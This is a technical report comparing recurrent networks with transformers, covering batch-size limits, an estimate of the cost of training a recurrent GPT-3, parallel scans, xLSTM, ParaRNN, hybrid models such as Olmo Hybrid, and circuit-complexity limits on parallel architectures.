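Data parallelism needs large batches, and beyond some size a larger batch stops helping. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. Doubling a small batch removes much of the noise, so training needs about half as many updates. Once the batch is large enough to give nearly the right gradient, doubling it mostly wastes computation.

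McCandlish and colleagues express this as a trade-off. Let S be the smallest number of updates that can reach a given loss, and E the smallest amount of training data that can reach it. The critical batch size is K = E/S, and a run with batch size B needs

- S × (1 + K/B) updates
- E × (1 + B/K) training data

At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data. Using a batch four times larger takes 37.5 per cent fewer updates but 2.5 times as much data.

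McCandlish and colleagues report that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls, and that model size affects it mainly through the loss the model reaches. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data. If both findings hold for recurrent networks, a recurrent model trained on as much text as GPT-3 could use batches about as large as GPT-3's.

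Puri and colleagues came close to that size. Their largest batches had 32,768 pieces of text with 256 characters each, for a total of 8.4 million characters, or roughly 2 million tokens. With these batches, the network ended at 1.132 bits per character, compared with 1.102 for batches a sixteenth as large, and needed about twice as much text. Some of this difference may come from the training settings. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) stresses that engineers must retune these for every batch size, but Puri and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for all five batch sizes in their full runs.

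### A recurrent network with GPT-3's training settings

A recurrent network processes one token from every sequence at each step, so if a batch has B tokens in sequences of n tokens each, the network can process B/n tokens at once. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 3.2 million and sequences of 2,048, or about 94,000 updates. With the same batches, an LSTM would process about 1,560 tokens at each of the 2,048 steps in an update.

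*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), a paper from Baidu, models the closest published equivalent, which is training an LSTM with 23.8 billion weights on 77 billion words of text. One pass through the text would take 84 years on a single chip similar to a V100. Using a more efficient version of the LSTM and 2,048 chips would cut this to 7.2 days, with the chips running at 14.5 per cent of their peak speed. But that pass would use only about a hundredth of the FLOP used to train GPT-3.

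The following estimate for GPT-3's full scale is this report's own. It assumes an LSTM with GPT-3's width of 12,288 units. Each layer has 8 × 12,288² weights, or about 1.2 billion, so 145 layers have about 175 billion. The assumed cluster has 9,280 V100 GPUs, slightly fewer than the 10,000 GPUs in the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI. It runs eight copies of the network, and each copy uses eight GPUs per layer. Each copy processes 195 sequences, and each GPU holds about 151 million weights.

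**Arithmetic.** At each position, a chip performs 59 billion operations in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second. Judging by the timings that Puri and colleagues published, their chips ran at about a third of this speed with 256 sequences per chip, and at about a fifth with a larger network and 96 sequences per chip. At a quarter of peak speed, the arithmetic for both passes takes 5.7 milliseconds per position.

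The eight chips that share a layer exchange 4.8 megabytes of new state and receive another 4.8 megabytes from the layer below. This communication takes 0.17 milliseconds in each direction at 56 gigabytes per second, the link speed that Hestness and colleagues assumed. Averaging the gradients of the eight copies adds about 0.01 seconds per update.

**Serial delay.** Suppose that launching operations and waiting for the slowest chip adds 0.05 milliseconds per position in each direction.

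Together these take 6.1 milliseconds per position. The last layer starts 144 positions after the first, so an update takes 2,192 of these 6.1-millisecond periods, or 13.4 seconds. The whole run takes about 15 days.

Arithmetic takes 93 per cent of the time, so it is the main limit on speed. The serial delay, the supposed obstacle to using recurrent networks, adds up to less than six hours over the whole run. A delay ten times as long would add about two days. A transformer with the same number of operations, running at a third to a half of peak speed, would need six to nine days on the same chips. The recurrent network would therefore take about twice as long, which is close to the 1.7- to 2-fold gap in chip time between RNMT+ and the big transformer.

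A network with 145 LSTM layers might not train well, though. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. They reached eight layers in each half of GNMT by adding each layer's input to its output, and thought this method would allow much deeper networks. But Hestness and colleagues reported that most recurrent models no longer gained accuracy from extra layers. More encouragingly, *ParaRNN* (2025) reports smooth training of LSTM variants with 7 billion weights.

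A network with only eight layers would need to be about 52,000 units wide to have 175 billion weights. Each layer would then need far more than eight chips, spread over many servers. Connections between servers are slower than those within a server, so communication, instead of arithmetic, could limit training speed.

### Much longer texts

The result depends on sequence length. With 128,000 tokens per sequence, a batch of 3.2 million tokens has only 25 sequences, or about three for each of the eight copies. A chip must still read all its weights at every position, but now uses each one only about three times per read. At 70 per cent of the V100's peak memory bandwidth, reading takes 0.48 milliseconds in each direction, far longer than the arithmetic does, so the run would take about five months.

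A different layout shortens the run to about a month. It uses only one copy of the network, with 64 chips for each layer, so each chip reads just 19 megabytes of recurrent weights at each position. Each chip can also compute the products with the layer below for many positions at a time. The serial delay then becomes the largest part of the running time.

| | 2,048 tokens | 128,000 tokens, 8 copies | 128,000 tokens, 1 copy |
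|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences per copy | 195 | 3 | 25 |
| Arithmetic or reading weights | 5.7 ms | 0.96 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Communication | 0.34 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Serial delay | 0.10 ms | 0.10 ms | 0.10 ms |
| Binding limit | arithmetic | memory bandwidth | serial delay |
| Length of run | 15 days | 5 months | 1 month |

Each time covers the forward and backward passes for one position. The last column is optimistic, because 64 chips in eight servers may need more than 0.05 milliseconds to exchange a state. At 0.2 milliseconds, the run would take two and a half months. A transformer would also slow down on such long texts, since comparing every token with all earlier ones would nearly double its arithmetic, and it would need roughly 12 to 18 days.

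Larger batches would help only a little. If 3.2 million tokens is the critical batch size, a batch four times as large would give the LSTM 100 sequences per step and reduce the number of updates by 37.5 per cent, but the run would need 750 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.

Engineers could also cut long texts into pieces. Radford and colleagues trained on pieces of 256 bytes and carried the state over from each piece to the next, so the network still received information from earlier pieces. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, a batch would again have 1,560 sequences, however long the texts were. But the gradient stops at the start of each piece. If the network makes an error because it has lost information from an earlier piece, training can't directly teach it to keep that information. Learning such long-range connections is much of the reason for training on long texts.

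### What was impossible and what was only slow

Some versions of a recurrent GPT-3 were out of reach. The 32 chips that Jozefowicz and colleagues used would have needed about 290 years to perform the FLOP in GPT-3's training at the speed they achieved. That was a limit of 2016 hardware, since a transformer would have needed more than 70 years on the same chips even at their peak speed. Recurrence itself imposes a serial delay that extra chips cannot remove. Because of this delay, the run would take longer than an afternoon with sequences of 2,048 tokens, and at least two weeks with uncut sequences of 128,000 tokens.

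A recurrent network of GPT-3's size could therefore have been trained on the same text in 2020. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, the 15-day run would have cost about $4.8 million, compared with $2 million to $3 million for the transformer. OpenAI could probably have paid the difference if it had expected a better model.

Slow training also held back the research needed before a recurrent network could be trained at GPT-3's scale. Wu and colleagues wrote that it was slowing "the rate of experimental turnaround time and innovation" in neural translation. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports only two experiments on a benchmark of 0.8 billion words, because each took weeks. Radford and colleagues compared designs on smaller models before choosing one for their month-long run. A team that can run only a few large experiments a year is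 slow to learn which settings work, and a 175-billion-weight LSTM with 145 layers would have needed many such experiments.

Better software and more chips removed part of this handicap, cutting the review model's training time from a month to four hours. The rest is harder to remove for long sequences, because the delay from processing tokens one at a time hardly depends on the size of the network. Even a tiny LSTM would need about two weeks for 94,000 updates on uncut sequences of 128,000 tokens, while a small transformer could finish much sooner on enough chips.

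By 2020 there was also little reason to train a recurrent network at this scale. Kaplan and colleagues had just shown that transformers improved predictably with scale and that LSTMs predicted later tokens in the context less well than transformers did. An LSTM with as many weights as GPT-3 and the same training text would probably have been a worse model. If it needed 352 times as much compute to match GPT-3, as Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation suggests for a smaller budget, the 15-day run would take about 14 years. Nearly all of that time would come from the LSTM learning less from each operation, and only a factor of about two from reading tokens in order. The 352 figure is very uncertain, and a recurrent network with attention might have needed far less compute.

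## Whether the gap closes when recurrent networks are trained in parallel

Some recurrent networks without attention can train on all positions of a text at once, as the transformer does. They offer the most direct test of what parallel training contributes. They should match the transformer if it beat the LSTM because it trained in parallel, but fall behind if it won through direct access to earlier tokens. In experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights, they have matched or beaten the transformer's loss. They are still worse at recalling exact details from long texts, so developers who use them in large models keep some attention layers.

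### The parallel scan

A chip can process a recurrence in parallel if each step is simple enough. Take a state that is a single number, with the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the network computes aₜ and bₜ without using the previous state. Two steps in a row give

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A program can therefore store each step as a pair (a, b) and merge an earlier pair with a later one:

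(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) gives (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

This rule is associative, which means the grouping doesn't matter as long as the steps stay in order. The chip can merge steps 7 and 8 at the same time as steps 1 and 2, before it has computed any of the states.

Eight positions take three rounds. Each position merges its pair with the pair one place back in the first round, two places back in the second, and four places back in the third. The table shows the steps that each position's pair covers.

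| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

Suppose every a is 1/2, every b is 8, and h₀ is 0. Position 8 starts with the pair (1/2, 8). The three rounds turn it into (1/4, 12), then (1/16, 15), then (1/256, 15.9375). Since h₀ is 0, the second number in the last pair is h₈, and running the eight steps in order gives the same value.

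Doubling the length of the text adds only one round, so 2,048 tokens take 11 rounds and a million take 20. However, the method requires more arithmetic, with eight tokens taking 17 merges instead of eight steps. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that passes up and down a tree of merges. It needs about twice as many rounds, but its arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length.

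The scan doesn't work for the LSTM, because each step applies nonlinear functions to the previous state. Two such steps don't reduce to one step of the same form, so the combined formula gets longer with every step. Even for a linear recurrence, the scan is practical only if the multiplier is simple. If aₜ were a full matrix acting on a state of d numbers, each merge would take about d³ operations. Designers therefore use multipliers that take few operations to combine, such as one number for each component of the state.

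### Mamba and xLSTM

Mamba gives each component of its state its own decay factor. The gates of an LSTM at position 4 take h₃ as an input, but Mamba computes its decay factors at position 4 only from the layer's input there, so the chip can compute the factors for all positions before running the scan. In the upper layers, these factors can still depend on earlier words, because the layers below have mixed information from those words into the input.

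The mLSTM cell belongs to xLSTM, a family of networks that Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and his colleagues introduced in 2024. Its state is a matrix:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are single numbers, and kₜ and vₜ are a key and a value, as in attention. At each position, the network stores the value in the matrix under its key, and it reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query. The formula is linear in the state, so a parallel scan can compute the states.

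The mLSTM's matrix state also holds far more than an LSTM's state. An LSTM layer with a state of 1,000 numbers needs a million recurrent weights for each gate. An mLSTM layer with keys and values of 1,000 numbers needs a million weights to produce the keys and another million for the values, but its state can have up to a million numbers. The mLSTM therefore differs from the LSTM in the size of its state as well as in being trained in parallel.

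The xLSTM family has a second cell, sLSTM, whose gates still depend on the previous hidden state, so it has to process positions in order. The 7-billion-weight xLSTM model doesn't use sLSTM and therefore lacks the dependence that made the original LSTM sequential.

### The xLSTM scaling study

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that xLSTM models had a lower loss than transformers at every compute budget tested. They trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The runs took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about as much as training GPT-3.

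The largest of these runs used nearly a million times as much compute as the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early-style transformer. That scale is within the range Beck and colleagues covered, where a recurrent network without attention needed less compute than a transformer.

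The advantage came mainly from layers that need less compute. Beck and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best xLSTM had more weights than the best transformer. When they plotted loss against the number of weights, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line. A weight seems to have contributed about as much in either network, but the xLSTM had enough compute for more of them because it doesn't compare every token with all earlier ones.

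That saving depends on the length of the texts, which was 8,192 tokens in most runs. By a rough count, comparing tokens at this length adds about a sixth to the arithmetic of a transformer layer 4,096 wide and nearly doubles it for a layer 768 wide. Beck and colleagues also tried 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and the xLSTM's advantage grew with length.

The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, with full attention in every layer. Many newer transformers limit most layers to a window of recent tokens, which would remove much of the extra computation. The team trained both kinds of network with a recipe it had developed for xLSTM, although it tuned the learning rates for selected sizes of each. Three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, are affiliated with NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. A team with a stake in transformers might have found a smaller gap or none,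 but this doesn't make the result wrong.

The loss fell at almost the same rate in both networks as compute increased. Beck and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer, depending on how much text each model was trained on per weight. These aren't comparable with the exponents of Gundlach and colleagues, who subtracted an irreducible loss before fitting. At the widest gap, 0.047 against 0.050, xLSTM's saving would shrink by about 13 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. A difference that small could be noise, or it could arise because comparing tokens takes up a smaller share of a transformer's arithmetic as the model gets wider.

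Beck and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on tasks. A model with low loss can still have weak recall, as Jelassi and colleagues found when they tested Mamba models.

### Solving a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

Mamba and mLSTM can train in parallel because they give up the nonlinear recurrence. Apple's *ParaRNN* keeps it but solves for all the states of a text together rather than computing them in order. It treats the states as unknowns in one system of equations, hₜ − f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) = 0 for every position t, and solves the system by Newton's method.

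The program starts by guessing every state at once, computing each step as if the previous state were zero. It then applies each step to the guessed previous state and records the difference rₜ between the result and the guess for hₜ. A correction δₜ to one state also affects the next, by an amount that depends on the slope Jₜ of the step, so the corrections follow the rule

δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ

This is a linear recurrence, and a parallel scan can solve it. The program adds the corrections to the guesses and repeats the procedure.

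As an example, take hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁/2 + 1) with h₀ = 0:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| After one correction | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| Computed in order | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.895 |

A second correction brings all four states to within a millionth of the right values. Apple's researchers found that three corrections were enough for their networks at both the start and end of training. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs only one scan. In general, though, Newton's method is guaranteed to finish only after as many corrections as there are positions, and that many would take longer than running the steps in order.

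With full recurrent matrices, the slope Jₜ would be a large matrix, and the scan would take too much computation. The Apple team therefore simplified two older cells, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar design from 2014 with fewer gates. In the simplified versions, ParaLSTM and ParaGRU, each component of the state depends on its own past but not on the past of the other components. The simple recurrent units of 2017 had the same restriction. ParaLSTM and ParaGRU also differ from the recurrent networks of 2016 in other ways. The team merged the LSTM's input and forget gates and put the cells into a modern transformer's framework, with a feed-forward network after each recurrent layer. It also added a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a gated normalisation layer, both taken from Mamba.

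The parallel method ran these cells up to 665 times as fast as step-by-step execution, though a whole training run would not speed up by the same factor. The baseline was a plain sequential program. Using persistent kernels in it, which avoid rereading the weights at every position, would probably have reduced the speedup.

The team trained each network at four sizes on web text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The smallest models trained on 10.5 billion tokens and the largest on 138 billion. The table gives the perplexities.

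| Network | 400 million weights | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |

ParaLSTM did clearly worse than the transformer at the smallest size, matched it at 2.9 billion weights and did better at 7 billion. Its loss fell by 0.70 nats from the smallest size to the largest, while the transformer's fell by 0.58. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for the LSTM.

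The transformer may have been a weak baseline at the largest size. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, had 3 per cent lower perplexity than the transformer at 400 million weights and 10 per cent lower at 7 billion. For each network and size, the team tried only three learning rates and three settings of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The larger transformers may have needed more tuning.

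Task scores were also more mixed than the perplexities. At 7 billion weights, ParaLSTM beat the transformer by 37.5 per cent to 34.3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but lost by 57.7 to 61.5 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. At 2.9 billion weights, ParaLSTM had a slightly lower perplexity than the transformer but scored only 24.2 per cent on the science questions, against 30.7.

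Parallel training removed most of the LSTM's speed disadvantage. At 7 billion weights, a training step took 715 milliseconds for ParaLSTM, 613 for ParaGRU and 520 for the transformer, so the recurrent networks took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

*ParaRNN* also tests single-layer networks on artificial sequences of 100 tokens. In the recall task, the network had to give the value that had appeared with each key. The two-hop task required two lookups in a row, and the parity task required telling whether a string contained an odd number of ones.

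| Task | Mamba2 | ParaLSTM | ParaGRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 51% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Two hops | 98% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The parity result is the best evidence that the nonlinear recurrence matters, because the team tested the three recurrent networks as bare cells and guessing would score 50 per cent. The other two results are less informative. None of the recurrent networks could do those tasks without the added convolution and gating. Sanford and colleagues' construction uses three layers for two hops, so a one-layer transformer was likely to struggle. A sequence of 100 tokens is also too short to test the limits of a fixed-size state.

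### Parallel training and short gradient paths

Faster execution doesn't shorten the path between distant words. In *ParaRNN*, the gradient from a late error still passes through every position back to an early word, so it can still shrink towards zero. A method from June 2026 shortens this path as well, which makes it possible to distinguish the benefit of a shorter path from the benefit of speed.

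*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes how a transformer can teach a recurrent network what to remember. The transformer compresses a stretch of text into a fixed-size memory, from which a second transformer has to predict the text that follows. The recurrent network then learns to produce the memory for the next position from the current memory and the next token. Because the first transformer supplies the memory for every position, the recurrent network can be trained on any step without running the earlier ones, and gradients don't have to pass back through a long chain of steps.

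When the recurrent network runs on its own memories instead of the teacher's, its errors build up. The researchers corrected this with a short second phase, in which the network processed each sequence in order. This phase took 300 updates, compared with 150,000 in the first, and used less than 1 per cent as much arithmetic. On a set of children's stories, the test loss was 2.5 after the first phase and 0.5 after both.

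On these stories, parallel training only saved time. The new method needed about as many operations and as much text as ordinary training to reach the same loss. In another task, the network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, 784 pixels to an image, and had to remember pixels from rows far above to recognise a stroke. Here the new method also learned more from each operation and each image. The *ParaRNN* method, which runs in parallel but lacks short gradient paths, roughly matched the new method on the stories but fell well behind on the digits.

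These experiments were small, with each run taking at most two days on one GPU. The method failed on ordinary stacked LSTMs, apparently because the teacher's memories didn't fit their layered state. It worked with LSTM-style gates only when transformer blocks computed them. The researchers also found that training with *ParaRNN* sometimes became unstable, probably when small changes in the state began to grow from one position to the next and Newton's method stopped converging.

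Other researchers have changed the recurrence itself. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (Gaudreault and Mao, 2026) merges neighbouring positions with a gated nonlinear function, then merges the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, as in a scan. But nonlinear merging isn't associative, so a fixed tree has to determine the grouping, and the network is no longer an LSTM. It solved more artificial-language tasks than an LSTM or a transformer did.

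In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) kept training sequential and asked whether recurrence could replace some of a network's depth. They fed a transformer's final output at each token back into its first layer at the next token. At a small compute budget, the best recurrent model had two layers and reached a loss of about 3.51 after training on about a billion tokens of web text. The best model without the feedback needed 16 layers to do about as well, and used roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token.

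A shallower network needs fewer layer computations in a row for each token, which would make sequential training faster, but the saving is small compared with that from processing all positions together. With the feedback, two layers and 2,048 tokens still take 4,096 layer computations in a row, compared with 16 in the ordinary transformer. These models also kept attention over the most recent 128 or 1,024 tokens, so their results don't isolate the effect of recurrence.

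### Hybrid models in current use

Developers of large models have mostly combined recurrence with attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest comparison of such a hybrid with a transformer at full scale. They started from Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. A quarter of its layers have full attention, and the rest attend only to a window of recent tokens. They replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same settings as Olmo 3 and at about the same speed.

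Gated DeltaNet's state is a matrix, like mLSTM's. Before it writes a value under a key, it partly erases what the matrix already holds under that key. The update is still linear in the state, so it can be computed in parallel. Yau and colleagues list Gated DeltaNet with Mamba and mLSTM among the networks that use the same merging rule.

The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer. Since the two models do similar arithmetic per token, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. After Merrill and colleagues extended both models to long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. At 4,000 tokens it scored lower, 92.8 against 95.8. Merrill and colleagues attribute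 the gains partly to the wider range of computations that the two kinds of layer can do together.

A smaller study, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), found no such gain in loss. It compared several hybrids with a full-attention transformer at about half a billion weights, and their loss curves nearly coincided. The hybrids' performance on long texts differed widely early in training, but the gaps shrank with more training. The advantage in *Olmo Hybrid* may therefore depend on the particular recurrent layer or on the size of the model. Neither study suggests that replacing most of the attention layers makes the loss worse.

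Some of the largest open models are also hybrids. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi team announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and accepts up to a million tokens of input. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention, according to a company statement in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. Despite its name, Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the company's 2025 hybrid. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H are hybrids too.

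The designers keep attention mainly because a fixed-size state limits copying and recall, as Merrill and colleagues note. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, each head of a recurrent layer in a typical hybrid has a state of about 128 × 128 numbers, which can hold about 128 associations between keys and values. A query retrieves a value without interference only if that value's key is perpendicular to all the others, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys. The fixed-size state does save memory. In *Olmo Hybrid*, a recurrent layer stores 0.55 million numbers however long the text is, while a full-attention layer of a common, memory-saving type would store 67 million for 32,000 tokens.

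*Physics of Language Models* (2026) divides the work between recurrent and attention layers in a similar way. Recurrent layers are good at storing knowledge and at skills that need only a very short context, but attention is needed to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. Recurrent layers learn this kind of recall far more slowly than attention does, so even much longer training is unlikely to let them replace attention over very long texts.

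The recurrent layers also contribute to recall in a hybrid. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced how hybrids look up earlier information and found that the recurrent layers construct the query that the attention layer then uses to locate that information.

### The LSTM's poorer exponent

Parallel training can't explain the LSTM's poorer scaling exponent, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not time. The LSTM's lack of attention is also an unlikely explanation, because xLSTM, Mamba2 and ParaLSTM lack attention too, and their loss falls about as fast as a transformer's or faster. A network therefore doesn't need attention to scale well on ordinary text of a few thousand tokens.

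The LSTMs in the scaling experiment had one layer and very few recurrent weights, while ParaLSTM had 24 to 32 layers, with a feed-forward network after each one and connections that add a layer's input to its output. ParaLSTM's success suggests that much of the LSTM's disadvantage came from lacking this depth and these additional parts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has published a run at this scale that uses the original LSTM, with its full recurrent matrices, in the same framework.

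Recent work on scaling makes such an explanation plausible. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that changes to a transformer's design can alter its scaling exponent, which many researchers had thought fixed. Making the network deeper during training changed the exponent most. One of their models, with 7.4 billion weights, matched a 13-billion-weight GPT-3 model on a set of benchmarks using about a twentieth of the compute.

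Liu and Gore think exponents rarely change, but near-equal exponents would also fit their theory. Two of the mechanisms they rely on, averaging the contributions of many layers and the softmax, are present in xLSTM and ParaLSTM as well as in transformers. Under either account, the LSTM's slope could be poor because the network is shallow.

If so, the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the switch to transformers overstates what attention or parallel training contributed. Much of the gain would come from using a deep, well-designed network instead of a shallow one. Engineers could have built such a network around a recurrent layer, but slow sequential training made that design harder to discover.

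## What parallel computation gives up

A recurrent network takes more sequential steps on a longer text, but a transformer processes any text in the same number of layers. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer, so the transformer may have given up the ability to solve them in one pass in return for speed. That would favour the efficiency view, since the faster network would also be less capable. But the same change gave the transformer direct access to earlier tokens, so neither network can do everything the other can.

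### Parity and shuffled cups

To find the parity of a string of bits, a recurrent network needs only one bit of state, which it flips whenever it reads a 1. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a network can instead count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd.

In the game of shuffled cups, a ball lies under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping two cups at a time. Here the order of the swaps does matter. If the ball starts at position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. Counting how often each pair was swapped is therefore not enough to locate the ball.

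Following a thousand swaps one at a time takes a thousand steps. A parallel scan, which merges neighbouring swaps, takes only 10 rounds, or 20 for a million swaps. Nobody has found a method that uses a practical number of processors and keeps the number of rounds fixed as the number of swaps grows, and most theorists believe that none exists.

Researchers call such tasks state tracking. Other examples are following a chess game from a list of moves and working out the value of a variable after a program has changed it many times.

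### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits of simple gates, each of which takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer. The circuits can get wider, but their size can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

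Parity belongs to TC⁰. The gates in the first layer test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. If three of five bits are 1, the first three tests succeed and the other two fail. A final gate checks whether more odd-numbered tests than even-numbered ones have succeeded. Here tests 1 and 3 outnumber test 2, so the number of 1s is odd. A longer string needs more gates in the first layer but no extra layers.

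Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs work. Each operation in a layer is replaced with a small circuit of fixed depth, which needs gates that count because attention takes averages. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has fixed depth.

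The result doesn't depend much on the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical. With a fixed number of bits per number, as on real chips, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no counting gates and doesn't contain parity.

Tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and that most theorists believe to be larger. If they are right, every transformer will get the ball's location wrong in some games once there are enough swaps. Under similar conjectures, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also implies that transformers can't exactly solve large systems of linear equations or general planning problems. These limits are all conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller even than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial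 time. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August 2026.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that the limit comes from parallelism itself, so any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. They called this the "parallelism tradeoff" and described the idea as speculative. They also suggested that the limits could help learning by narrowing the range of functions to search, though they had no evidence for this.

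The theorem applies to texts of unlimited length, so it does little to limit models at realistic lengths. Large transformers have dozens of layers, and merging a million swaps takes 20 rounds. If each round takes one or two layers, such a model could in principle track the cups through any text it accepts. Like the bound on k-hop lookups, the theorem separates the architectures but doesn't show that a real model must fail.

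### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much computing power different recurrent networks keep and how much parallelism they give up to keep it. They measured parallelism by the depth of a circuit whose gates take only two inputs each, which is closer to real hardware. By this measure, a transformer needs a depth of about log n for a text of n tokens, or 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. The last column of the table compares the other networks with this depth.

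| Network | Class | A hardest problem in the class | Depth relative to a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba | TC⁰ | majority vote of many bits | 1 |
| Linear networks that reorder and rescale their state | NC¹ | tracking five cups | about 1 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC¹ | sign of an entry in a long product of 3 × 3 matrices | about 3 |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, precision growing as log n | L | following a path through a graph | 16 to 20 |
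| Nonlinear recurrent network, much higher precision | P | evaluating any logic circuit | probably no efficient parallel method |

As far as anyone knows, nonlinear recurrence is harder to run in parallel. This holds even for the Newton's method used in *ParaRNN*, since Merrill and colleagues note that its running time on well-behaved recurrences grows as the square of log n. But linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet can track the cups and still train with almost as much parallelism as a transformer, so the transformer gave up more capability than parallel training required.

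Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, is based on DeltaNet, which has an erasing step before each write. At full strength, this step can replace each of two numbers, x and y, with their average. Doubling the strength overshoots the average and swaps the two numbers. Mamba's decay factors can't make this swap, because their product is the same in any order. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues used the doubled version, but they note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

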